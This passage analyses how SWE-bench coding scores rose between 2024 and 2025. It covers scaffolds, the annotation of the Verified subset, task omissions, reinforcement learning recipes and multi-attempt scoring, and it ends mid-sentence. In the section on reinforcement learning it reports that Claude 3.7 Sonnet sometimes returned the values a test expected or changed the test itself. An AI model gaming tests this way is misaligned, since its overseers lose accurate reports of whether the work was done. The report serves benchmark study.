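Changing the model had a smaller effect than changing the scaffold in this period. Xia and colleagues collected figures for SWE-agent on Lite, where the scaffold stays the same and only the model changes. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, resolved 55 tasks, one more than GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model from June, resolved 69, or 15 more than GPT-4 Turbo. That gain is about a fifth of the 77-task difference between retrieval and CodeR.

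A commercial agent called Aide held the Lite record in early August, solving 129 tasks (43%). It combined a new scaffold with two newer models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the full set, the solve rate rose from 1.96% to 20%. SWE-agent had already covered more than half of that rise with a 2023 model, reaching 12.47%, so scaffolds probably account for most of the gain there too.

The effect of scaffolds mattered to OpenAI because it used SWE-bench to judge how far its models could act on their own, as part of its assessment of dangerous capabilities. Testing GPT-4 Turbo only with retrieval would have given a solve rate a tenth of what outsiders achieved with the model within months. OpenAI concluded that it should repeat such tests after training a model as well as before, since other people's software can make a finished model considerably more capable.

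## How the Verified subset was chosen and what it did to the scores

While adapting SWE-bench for its risk assessments, OpenAI found tasks that seemed impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill, and concluded that the benchmark understated models' abilities. Some tests rejected correct fixes because they checked details that the issue did not mention. Some issues were too vague to identify the right fix. Some projects were hard to install reliably, so their tests could fail regardless of the patch.

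OpenAI and the SWE-bench team created Verified to leave out tasks with unfair tests or vague issue descriptions. To deal with installation problems, they also wrote a new grading program that runs each task in a Docker container, a sealed environment with its own copy of the software the task needs.

### A warning that the issue never mentions

OpenAI's example of an unfair task is scikit-learn-14520, from a machine-learning library. One of the library's tools for turning documents into tables of word weights accepts an option called `copy`. A user noticed that the code ignored this option and always used `False`. In the report, the user pointed to the two relevant lines and asked whether they had missed something.

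The maintainers temporarily kept the option and added a warning for anyone who used it, though a programmer could reasonably have made the option work or removed it. They settled the warning's wording in the pull request discussion, which the AI system cannot read. The new test passes only if the code issues a warning that begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and then names 0.24 as the version that will remove the option.

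An agent would score zero for making the option work, although the user seemed to want that. If it guessed that a warning was needed, it would still have to match the maintainers' wording and both version numbers.

In a fair task, the issue and the test require the same behavior. OpenAI gives an example from SymPy, an algebra library, in which a user reported that a function crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The new test checks that the function returns the right result for that expression, so any patch that fixes the crash will pass.

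### Three annotators for each task

OpenAI drew 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks at random and recruited 93 developers with Python experience to screen them. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them as an entrance test for the developers. The developers did not need prior knowledge of the projects, but they had time to study each codebase.

Three annotators worked separately on every task. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* set out these steps:

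1. Open the original pull request and study it along with the relevant code.
2. Read the issue, without following links or reading the later discussion, and rate how clearly it describes what is wanted.
3. Read the gold patch and the new tests, and rate whether the tests would accept all reasonable solutions.
4. Estimate how long an experienced engineer would need for the fix.
5. Report any other major problem with the task, and give a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

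Both quality ratings run from 0 to 3, and annotators had to explain each one in at least 100 characters.

| Label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear about what a solution must do | Accept every possible solution |
| 1 | Has gaps, but one reading is sensible | Accept most correct solutions, perhaps not unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, so a successful solution is unclear | May reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
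| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad or about something else |

The instructions use scikit-learn-14520 as the example of a 2 for its issue and a 3 for its tests.

For each question, OpenAI kept the most severe of the three labels. It removed a task if either of the resulting labels was a 2 or a 3, or if an annotator had reported another major problem. One annotator's objection could therefore remove a task, even when the other two saw nothing wrong.

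This rule throws out many good tasks to catch more bad ones. If the three annotators err independently and each wrongly objects to one good task in ten, only 73% of good tasks survive (0.9³). If each notices a particular fault half the time, all three miss it one time in eight. OpenAI audited part of Verified in 2026 and found that some faulty tasks had got through.

The instructions also had weaknesses. Annotators studied the solution before they rated the issue, and a vague request can look clearer to someone who already knows the solution. The question about tests covered only those that reject good patches, so annotators could report a test that would accept a bad patch only under "other issues".

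### What the filter removed

At least one annotator objected to the issue text in 38.3% of the tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other reported problems. The first two figures add up to 99.4%, which is 31.1 points more than the share removed, so at least 31.1% of all tasks must have had both faults. At least four fifths of the tasks with vague issues therefore also had unfair tests, which makes sense because a vague issue leaves out details that a test may then check.

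These percentages depend heavily on the one-objection rule, because the annotators often disagreed. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, measured the agreement in OpenAI's published labels with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and about 0 when they label at random. Researchers often treat 0.67 as the minimum for trusting labels. OpenAI's annotators reached 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the issues, though another passage of the same paper gives 0.21 for the issues.

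These values and OpenAI's percentages allow a rough estimate of how often all three annotators objected, assuming that alpha compares acceptable labels (0 or 1) with unacceptable ones (2 or 3), as Oliva and colleagues describe. By this estimate, all three objected to the tests in only about a fifth of tasks and were split on another 40% to 44%. All three found the issue too vague in at most 6% of tasks. A majority vote would therefore have removed considerably fewer than 68.3% of tasks, so that figure is a poor estimate of how much of SWE-bench was broken.

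Carelessness is probably not the main reason for the disagreement. Oliva and colleagues had seven software engineering researchers apply the same questions to 840 tasks from a similar collection, with two people on each task. The researchers spent about 882 hours over seven weeks and met regularly to discuss disagreements, but their weekly agreement never reached 0.67. Their agreement on tests fell to about zero in the worst week, when they were working on a project they did not know well. Oliva and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's campaign took 2,265 hours, which is about 27 minutes per annotator per task.

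### Difficulty labels

About 539 of the 1,699 tasks passed the filter. To get to 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour and drew the rest at random. The roughly 39 tasks left out of Verified were therefore mostly or entirely shorter ones.

The time estimates assume an experienced engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. The figures for changed lines come from Brand and Denain.

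| Estimated time for the fix | Tasks in Verified | Average lines changed by the gold patch |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 (39%) | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 (52%) | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 (8%) | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 (1%) | not reported |

Tasks estimated to take under an hour make up 91% of Verified, compared with 77.8% of the 1,699 tasks that the annotators screened. About 377 of the screened tasks had estimates over an hour, and if OpenAI kept all the acceptable ones, only 45 of them (12%) passed, compared with about 37% of the shorter tasks. Long tasks probably failed more often because larger fixes introduce more new names and behaviour, so their tests can check more details that the issue doesn't mention.

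The estimates may be too low in absolute terms. Brand and Denain cite a check by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which engineers completed six Verified tasks. The four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the projects.

The labels are better at separating easy tasks from hard ones. In its safety tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used 42 of the tasks rated as taking over an hour. The model solved an average of 9.65 of them, or 23%, compared with around 62% on Verified as a whole. Anthropic had set 50% on these hard tasks as one threshold for stricter safeguards, a warning sign that the overall score could not provide.

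### From 16% to 33.2%

GPT-4o had resolved 16% of the full set using Agentless, a fixed pipeline. With the same model and scaffold, OpenAI measured 33.2% on Verified (166 of 500 tasks), about double the earlier score.

Verified could have raised GPT-4o's score by including a larger share of easy tasks, in which case GPT-4o would have done no better at any given difficulty. It could also have done so by leaving out tasks that no system could fairly pass. OpenAI wanted the second effect because it aimed to measure ability more accurately at each level of difficulty.

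To separate the two, OpenAI ran GPT-4o with several public scaffolds, grouped the tasks by their time estimates and averaged the scores in each group. If Verified only had more short tasks, the average within each group would stay the same. The averages did stay roughly the same when OpenAI compared the full set with Lite, whose creators had deliberately picked easier tasks. With Verified, the averages rose within the groups, most clearly in the two groups below an hour, which contain most of the tasks.

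Verified's smaller share of tasks rated above an hour explains at most 2.7 points of GPT-4o's 17.2-point gain. The effect would be largest if GPT-4o never solved such a task. Its 16% on the full set would then mean it solved 20.6% of the shorter tasks (16 ÷ 0.778). Shorter tasks make up 91% of Verified, so the same success rate would give an overall score of 18.7% there. A shift from half-hour fixes to ten-minute fixes could explain some more, but most of the gain must have another cause.

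However, OpenAI's comparison does not distinguish impossible tasks from vague ones. Annotators were told to estimate the time as if someone had already clarified any ambiguous issue, so a vague task that a programmer could solve with a lucky guess might go into the group under 15 minutes. Removing it would raise that group's average, just as removing an impossible task would. The groups are also broad, so the filter may have kept the easier tasks within each one.

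### The success rate on the removed tasks

A short calculation gives an idea of how many removed tasks were possible. The score on the full set is a weighted average of the scores on the tasks that pass the filter and those that fail it:

overall rate = share kept × rate on kept tasks + share removed × rate on removed tasks

OpenAI removed 68.3% and kept 31.7%. If *x* is GPT-4o's rate on the removed tasks, then

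16 = 0.317 × 33.2 + 0.683*x*

and *x* is about 8%. GPT-4o was four times as successful on the tasks that OpenAI kept, but it did not fail everywhere else. If the same proportions apply to the whole benchmark, about 1,570 of the 2,294 tasks would fail the filter, and GPT-4o solved about 126 of them. That is a third of all its successes on the full set.

The share of removed tasks that were possible must be higher than 8%, because GPT-4o also failed most of the fair tasks. If the possible ones were as easy as the tasks in Verified, GPT-4o would have solved 33.2% of them, which means about a quarter of the removed tasks were possible (8 ÷ 33.2). If they were harder, which seems likely given how many long tasks the filter removed, the share was larger. Many removed tasks were therefore hard or unfair but not impossible. This fits the rating scale, since a 2 for the tests means only that they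 may reject some reasonable solutions, and a model that happens to choose the expected solution will pass.

The calculation treats Verified as representative of all the tasks that passed the filter, although OpenAI did not draw it entirely at random. This matters little because OpenAI left out only about 39 acceptable tasks. Depending on how many of these GPT-4o would have solved, its solve rate on all the acceptable tasks would be between 31% and 38%, and *x* would be between about 6% and 9%. Sampling error has a larger effect, giving a range for *x* of roughly 5% to 11%.

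Differences in the setup are harder to account for. OpenAI ran each scaffold once, with default settings or the closest documented ones, and introduced a new grading program along with Verified. If the 16% came from the older program, faulty installations may have caused some correct patches to fail, and part of the increase would then come from better installation. The version of Agentless also matters, since a later one reached 38.8% on Verified with the same GPT-4o.

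Models may also have solved some of the removed tasks by reproducing memorized human fixes, which can include names or messages that could not be guessed.

### The 2023 systems on the new set

The Verified leaderboard also includes older systems, so models from 2023 can be compared with later ones on the same 500 tasks. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the Lite and Verified leaderboards as of 15 December 2024. The table adds each system's full-set score and the result of the calculation above.

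| System | Full set | Lite | Verified | Implied rate on removed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 2.67% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Retrieval, Claude 2 | 1.96% | 3.00% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Retrieval, Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 4.33% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus | 10.46% | 11.67% | 18.2% | 6.9% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo | 12.47% | 18.00% | 22.4% | 7.9% |

Every system scored between 1.7 and 2.3 times as high on Verified as on the full set, so the doubling of GPT-4o's score was not specific to Agentless. By the same reasoning as before, the two SWE-agent rows suggest that at least 35% to 38% of the removed tasks were possible, compared with a quarter from GPT-4o's results. The retrieval rows are less useful here because they depend on so few successes.

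All five systems also did better on Verified than on Lite. The difference is negligible for GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval but more than 6 points for SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus. Switching a chart from Lite to Verified in August 2024 therefore also creates an artificial jump, though usually a smaller one than switching from the full set does.

Claude 2 solved 22 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 4.4% (95% interval 2.6% to 6.2%). The three smaller models from the 2023 experiments remained close to zero. The two sizes of SWE-Llama solved 1.4% and 1.2%, and ChatGPT-3.5 solved 0.4%.

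The rise to 97% in September 2026 therefore means going from 22 solved tasks to 485 out of the same 500. Changing the starting point reduces the increase from about 49-fold to 22-fold, but only from 95 to 92.6 in percentage points.

Early progress looks steeper on Verified. SWE-agent had reached 22.4% with GPT-4 Turbo, and a version of the commercial agent Gru dated 24 August 2024, within two weeks of Verified's release, reached 45.2%. That was the highest score up to that month in the list that Yu and colleagues reproduce, but they left out systems whose developers had not published their patches, so the actual record may have been higher.

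### Scores on fewer than 500 tasks

The new marking program did not solve every installation problem, and some developers leave out tasks that do not run properly on their computers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 on Verified, but this covers only 477 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI left out the other 23 because their solutions did not reliably pass on its infrastructure.

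Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, reports results for 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The other 16 had problems, typically tests that needed internet access or projects that were incompatible with their listed software versions. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks, then fixed the problems and tested later models on all 500.

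Leaving out a task that rejects every patch makes a score more accurate. But it also means that two "Verified" scores may refer to different sets of tasks. If a developer tests *m* of the 500 tasks and reports a score of *s* percent, the score on all 500 must be between

*sm*/500 and *sm*/500 + 100(500 − *m*)/500

GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 of the 500 tasks, which is about 357 successes. (No whole number of successes gives 74.9%, so the score is probably an average over several runs.) On all 500 tasks, it would have scored between 71.5%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 76.1%, if it solved them all.

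The true effect is probably closer to the middle of such a range. Epoch AI checked the effect of leaving out 16 tasks using public results for GPT-5 mini, which scored 59.9% on all 500 tasks and would have scored 59.8% without those 16. Other systems had solved 11 of the 16 at least once, so most of them could be solved on a properly configured computer.

OpenAI's 23 omissions are a different selection, spread unevenly across the projects. Seven come from the plotting library Matplotlib and only two from Django, which supplies nearly half of Verified. GPT-5's performance on the omitted tasks is unknown, so a lead of less than 3.4 points over a model tested on all 500 tasks could come entirely from the omissions.

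## Models trained to work as coding agents, October 2024 to August 2025

GPT-4o's score of 33.2% in August 2024 depended on Agentless, a pipeline that wrote 40 patches per task and chose among them. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.9%, and Anthropic reached almost the same score with a model that had only two simple tools. Before August 2024, better scaffolds had produced most of the gains. Over the following year, most of the gain probably came from the models, because developers had begun training them to search a codebase, edit files, run the code and try again.

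### From a third to three quarters

After the first row, the table leaves out the higher scores that developers reached by choosing among several attempts.

| Date | Model | Developer | Resolve rate | Tasks counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | OpenAI | 33.2% | 500 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | 49% | 500 |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | OpenAI | 71.7% | not reported |
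| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 62.3% | 500 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 63.8% | not reported |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | OpenAI | 68.1% | 477 |
| April 2025 | o3 (released version) | OpenAI | 69.1% | 477 |
| May 2025 | codex-1 | OpenAI | 72.1% | 477 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 72.5% | 500 |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 72.7% | 500 |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 74.5% | 500 |
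| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 74.9% | 477 |

Most of these figures agree with the developers' own announcements. The scores for codex-1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from two articles by the technology site Beebom, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark* and a report on the release of o3. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 63.7% on the 489 tasks that ran properly on the company's computers. Anthropic counted the other 11 tasks as failures in its main result, which lowers the score to the 62.3% that R&D World reports.

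The o3 preview brought the largest jump in solve rate. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* reported a score of 71.7% on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) confirms a lead of 22.8 points over o1, the company's previous model, which implies that o1 scored 48.9%. OpenAI gave each model five tries to generate a candidate patch but otherwise used no special strategy. o3 became available to customers in April 2025, and the released version scored 2.6 points lower than the preview, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

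Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 15.6 percentage points higher than the June 2024 version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added 13.3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 added another 10.4.

The August releases brought much smaller gains. Opus 4.1 resolved about ten more tasks than Opus 4, a difference well within the range of chance. In *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison described the gains across Anthropic's benchmarks as very small. GPT-5 beat o3 by 5.8 percentage points on the same 477 tasks, about the smallest gap that chance would be unlikely to explain. It is unclear whether GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 was ahead, because the 23 tasks OpenAI left out could easily reverse a lead of 0.4 points.

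Between December 2024 and August 2025, the highest announced score rose by only 3.2 points, while the best score from a model available to customers rose from about 49% to about 75%.

### Anthropic's two-tool scaffold

Anthropic's 49% record in October 2024 was only four points above the previous best, but it attracted attention because so little software surrounded the model. CodeR had divided the work among five agents, and Agentless had fixed the order of every step. Anthropic instead chose to leave nearly every decision to the model.

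The model had two tools and a short prompt that suggested an approach but did not require it. One tool ran commands in a Linux shell, and the other displayed, created and edited files. To change a file, the model gave the exact text to replace and the new text, and the tool made the change only if the old text occurred exactly once. Otherwise, it returned an error message so that the model could try again. As with Agentless, the model did not have to count lines. The run continued until the model ended it or reached the limit of 200,000 tokens.

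Anthropic published one successful 12-step run by the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which followed much the same course as GPT-4 Turbo's repair of the Pylint bug. The models differed more visibly on harder tasks, where the new model sometimes worked for more than 100 turns. Anthropic's staff read its runs and found that it corrected itself more often than older models and tried several different solutions, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had usually kept adjusting its first idea.

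Anthropic also ran its older models in this scaffold, so the scores isolate the effect of the model better than most comparisons do. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that the June version scored 33.4%. The new model solved about 78 more tasks. Changing the model inside SWE-agent had made a much smaller difference earlier in 2024.

Other developers soon copied the design. Ganhotra (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, compared the published runs and found that OpenHands, an open-source agent, had kept Anthropic's prompt and added a system message. Augment Code later started from Anthropic's design to build an agent that scored 65.4%, as the company explains in *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1*. The creators of SWE-bench now compare models in a simpler loop whose only tool is a shell, according to the SWE-bench website.

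A simple scaffold still takes work to get right. Anthropic tested how models might misuse its tools and rewrote the tool descriptions to prevent it. For example, models made mistakes with relative file paths after changing folders, so Anthropic made the edit tool accept only absolute paths.

Researchers at Princeton University, who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, measured a solve rate of 38% for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 11 points below Anthropic's figure. Their run cost $67 for the whole benchmark, or 13 cents per task. At Anthropic's price of $3 per million input tokens, 13 cents buys fewer than 45,000 tokens, while Anthropic reports that many successful runs needed over 100,000. Discounts for repeated text complicate this calculation, but a tighter budget likely explains part of the gap.

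### Reinforcement learning on repositories

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, including much finished code. That text contains few records of a programmer trying a search, misreading an error and changing course. Reinforcement learning fills this gap by having the model attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed.

On software tasks, the training program repeats these steps:

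1. It picks a task and starts a container with the repository, the issue and the software needed to run the code.
2. The model attempts the task several times. It chooses its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The program runs the tests on each patch. A typical reward is 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise.
4. It compares each attempt with the others on the same task.
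5. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens in better attempts more probable and those in worse attempts less probable.

One common method for the fourth step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It gives each attempt a value called its advantage:

advantage = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

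Here *r* is the attempt's reward, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Because successes are rarer in this group, each has an advantage of +1.73, compared with −0.58 for each failure, and so has a larger effect on the weight update.

The method gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so a pointless search in a successful run becomes slightly more likely along with the correct edit. Over thousands of attempts, pointless searches also appear in failures, and their effects mostly cancel. Habits such as rerunning the reproduction script appear more often in successes, so they become more likely.

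If all the attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, roughly Claude 2's level in 2023, eight attempts all fail 85% of the time (0.98⁸). With a 33% chance, they all fail only 4% of the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that this training became practical when it did partly because models could by then solve enough tasks to learn much from practice.

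The leading companies have disclosed only the outline of how they trained their models. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it increased the computing power for o3's reinforcement learning tenfold and also used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use tools. It said it trained GPT-5 on "real-world coding tasks" with companies that tested the model early. Anthropic wrote that it had optimised Claude 3.7 Sonnet somewhat less for mathematics and programming competitions and more for the work businesses use models for. None of these announcements gives the number of tasks, their origin or the reward, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of any score came from reinforcement learning.

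Rewarding a model for passing tests can also teach it to pass them without fixing the problem. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the model occasionally writing code that returned the exact values a test expected, or changing the test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) reports that the next models were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts on tasks prone to them. These shortcuts are of limited use on SWE-bench itself, where the model never receives the tests that decide its score.

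### Reasoning before acting

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, o1 and o3, to write a long chain of thought before answering. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a longer chain lets it do more calculation on a problem. It can also use its earlier conclusions and detect conflicts between them.

With the Django login bug, for example, a model that first works through the possible inputs is more likely to notice that the password can be missing as well as the username. In an agent loop, the model can reason this way again after every command to interpret the new output.

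OpenAI's scores are consistent with reasoning improving solve rates. Its first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 8.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, and o1 scored 15.7 points higher than GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and GPT-4.1, a model without a separate reasoning phase. On the same 477 tasks, o3 scored 69.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%. The models also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

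Anthropic's results make it doubtful that a separate reasoning phase was necessary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models can also think at length before answering, but Anthropic turned this mode off for their main SWE-bench scores. In its Claude 4 announcement, Anthropic reported the higher of the scores with and without extended thinking. If it tested both, this implies that extended thinking did not improve the SWE-bench scores.

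The Claude models still wrote out some of their reasoning. They could write text between commands, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a third "planning" tool that encouraged it to write down its thoughts. Anthropic dropped the tool for Claude 4, and scores still rose. Running code also replaces some reasoning, since a model can test a guess instead of reasoning about whether it is right.

More reasoning did not always produce a higher score. GPT-5 scored higher than o3 with 22% fewer output tokens and 45% fewer tool calls. Later training had apparently made each step more useful.

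### What the open recipes add

Several research groups published their training data and methods in full. Their models scored well below the commercial ones, but their experiments show which kinds of training work.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, collected 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories, each with an environment for running its tests. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks and kept 491 successful runs. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model from Alibaba, to imitate those runs nearly tripled its score on Verified, from 7.0% to 20.6%. This was not reinforcement learning, because the model was not trained on its own attempts.

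Preparing an environment for each task is slow. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reduced this work by setting up a working repository once and then creating many bugs in it, for instance by asking a language model to rewrite a function with a subtle mistake or by undoing old fixes. A bug became a task if it made at least one existing test fail. This produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. They trained the same Qwen model on 5,016 successful runs, mostly by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it reached 40.2%. They used ten times as many examples as Pan and colleagues and a stronger model to generate most of them, so it is unclear which difference mattered more.

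In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Meta, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without running the code it wrote. They gave the model an issue and the relevant files, then compared its patch with the human fix. A patch in the wrong format scored −1, and any other patch scored between 0 and 1 depending on how closely its text matched the fix.

This reward is crude, because a correct solution that looks different scores poorly, but it needs no working environment and gives partial credit. In a test that supplied the right files, reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 5.4% to 34.8%. Much of the gain came from formatting, as the share of answers in the right format rose from 12% to 96%. Imitation training reached 29.6% on the same test, about five points below reinforcement learning.

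*DeepSWE* (Luo, Jain and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the process in the numbered steps above. Researchers from the Agentica project and the company Together AI trained Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, using only reinforcement learning. The model worked on about 4,500 tasks and received a reward of 1 if its patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise. To avoid training on the test, the researchers left out repositories that also appear in SWE-bench Verified. After six days on 64 graphics processors, the single-attempt score had risen from 23% to 42.2%. The scaffold stayed the same, so the 19-point gain came from training alone. It was larger than the gain between the June and October versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

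The method in *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) reached a higher score without reinforcement learning. A stronger open model changed a repository, described the change as a pull request, and then tried to reproduce it from the description alone. The researchers kept the runs whose patches overlapped enough with the original change, without running any tests. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate these runs scored 49.5%, and the researchers estimate that the method costs 26 times less than reinforcement learning for the same performance. It requires a stronger model to imitate, which the company with the best model does not have.

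| Recipe | Main training signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Imitation of 491 successful runs | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| SWE-RL, right files supplied | Similarity to the human fix | 5.4% | 34.8% |
| SWE-smith | Imitation of 5,016 successful runs | not directly comparable | 40.2% |
| DeepSWE | Passing tests | 23% | 42.2% |
| SERA | Imitation of runs with matching patches | not directly comparable | 49.5% |

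In the summer of 2025, the best commercial models still scored about 30 points higher than DeepSWE. Size alone doesn't fully explain the gap. In August, OpenAI released two models that anyone could download, and it reports a score of 60.7% for the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. That model has fewer parameters than DeepSWE, which has 32 billion, but scored 18 points higher. OpenAI's unpublished training data and methods probably account for much of that lead, though the two scores also come from different scaffolds.

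### Whether the labs trained for this benchmark

By 2025 a high SWE-bench Verified score had become a selling point. The method used to build the benchmark can also produce training data, since anyone can collect pull requests from other repositories in the same way and train a model on thousands of similar tasks. Critics therefore suspect that scores rose faster than the general ability to write software. Kaliaperumal similarly argues in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) that benchmarks leave less room for improvement soon after laboratories start to optimise for them, and that gains on the targeted test can overstate improvement in new settings.

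Training a model to use particular tools is another way to train for the test. Anthropic used the same shell and edit tools for every main SWE-bench score from October 2024 to *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025). The startup bloop built an agent on Claude Sonnet 4 and got its best result, about 71%, by removing its own custom tools. *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* describes the two that remained as tools Anthropic "has fine-tuned the model to use". If this is right, the scaffold's simplicity is a little misleading, because the model had already trained with those tools and learned some of what SWE-agent's designers wrote into commands and prompts.

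OpenAI also adjusted the prompt, giving GPT-5 a short instruction to verify its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI had tried the same instruction on o3, but it didn't help. Adjusting prompts this way is ordinary practice, but it means the 5.8-point gain compares each model under conditions that suited it.

The developers say they aim to make models useful for coding in general, and results on other tests give this some support. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 also includes scores on Aider polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and SWE-Lancer, which measures how much a model would have earned on real freelance jobs. GPT-5 scored 88.0% on Aider polyglot, compared with 79.6% for o3, and would have earned $112,000 on SWE-Lancer, compared with $86,000 for o3. A model trained narrowly on Python bug reports would be unlikely to improve that much on either test.

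The smaller GPT-5 mini gives the critics some support from the same announcement:

| Benchmark | o3 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.1% | 71.0% |
| Aider polyglot | 79.6% | 71.6% |
| SWE-Lancer | $86,000 | $75,000 |

GPT-5 mini matched or slightly beat o3 on SWE-bench Verified but was clearly behind on the other two tests, so ranking the models by SWE-bench alone would have overrated it. One explanation is that newer training favoured tasks like those in SWE-bench. Another is that fixing small bugs requires less knowledge than the other tests do, so a small model that works methodically can catch up on SWE-bench first.

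DeepSWE is the best evidence on whether such practice teaches anything beyond the training tasks. Its model gained 19 points on Verified without having trained on the repositories in it, so it must have learned something that carries over to unfamiliar Python projects. But its training tasks had the same form as the test, with a written issue, a working environment and tests to check the result. The experiment does not show how much would carry over to work without those features, and Epoch AI has the same doubt about private codebases.

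## Why one model has several scores

When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it gave two scores for the model on SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 72.7% with a single attempt at each task, and 80.2% when it made several attempts and other software picked the patch to submit.

Brand and Denain concluded that performance on SWE-bench depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's raw capabilities. A resolve rate therefore describes a combination of model, scaffold and number of attempts, and two scores for one model can differ by more than the scores of two successive models.

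### Several attempts, one submission

Anthropic describes the procedure behind the 80.2%:

1. The model attempts the task several times in the usual scaffold.
2. A program runs the repository's existing tests on each patch and discards any patch that breaks one of them.
3. A scoring model, which Anthropic uses internally to judge answers, ranks the remaining patches.
4. The program submits the patch with the highest rank, and the hidden tests decide whether it counts.

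The second step resembles the filter in Agentless. It removes patches that break working code, but a patch that changes nothing important would pass, because the existing tests did not detect the bug. The scoring model has to identify those useless patches without the hidden tests.

| Model | Tasks | One attempt | Several attempts, one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 63.7% | 70.3% |
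| Claude Opus 4 | 500 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 500 | 72.7% | 80.2% |

News reports, such as R&D World's, usually paired Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3% with its single-attempt score of 62.3%, a gain of 8 points. This comparison overstates the gain because the 70.3% leaves out 11 tasks that did not run properly, which the 62.3% counts as failures, according to Anthropic's appendix, reprinted in Notebookcheck's *Anthropic launches smarter Claude 3.7 Sonnet AI that can play Pokémon Red*. On the same 489 tasks, the gain was 6.6 points. Counting the 11 tasks as failures would lower the 70.3% to 68.8%.

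Sonnet 4 gained 7.5 points, or about 37 tasks, more than the 5.8-point difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Anthropic did not give the number of attempts, so nobody outside the company can work out how much computing power the gain required. Ten attempts would take about ten times the computing power of one, plus the computing power needed to rank them.

### Choosing a patch and counting any success

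Evaluators can also count a task as solved if any of several attempts passes the hidden tests. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) calls this pass@N, where N is the number of attempts, and Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) call it coverage.

If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task and its attempts are independent, then

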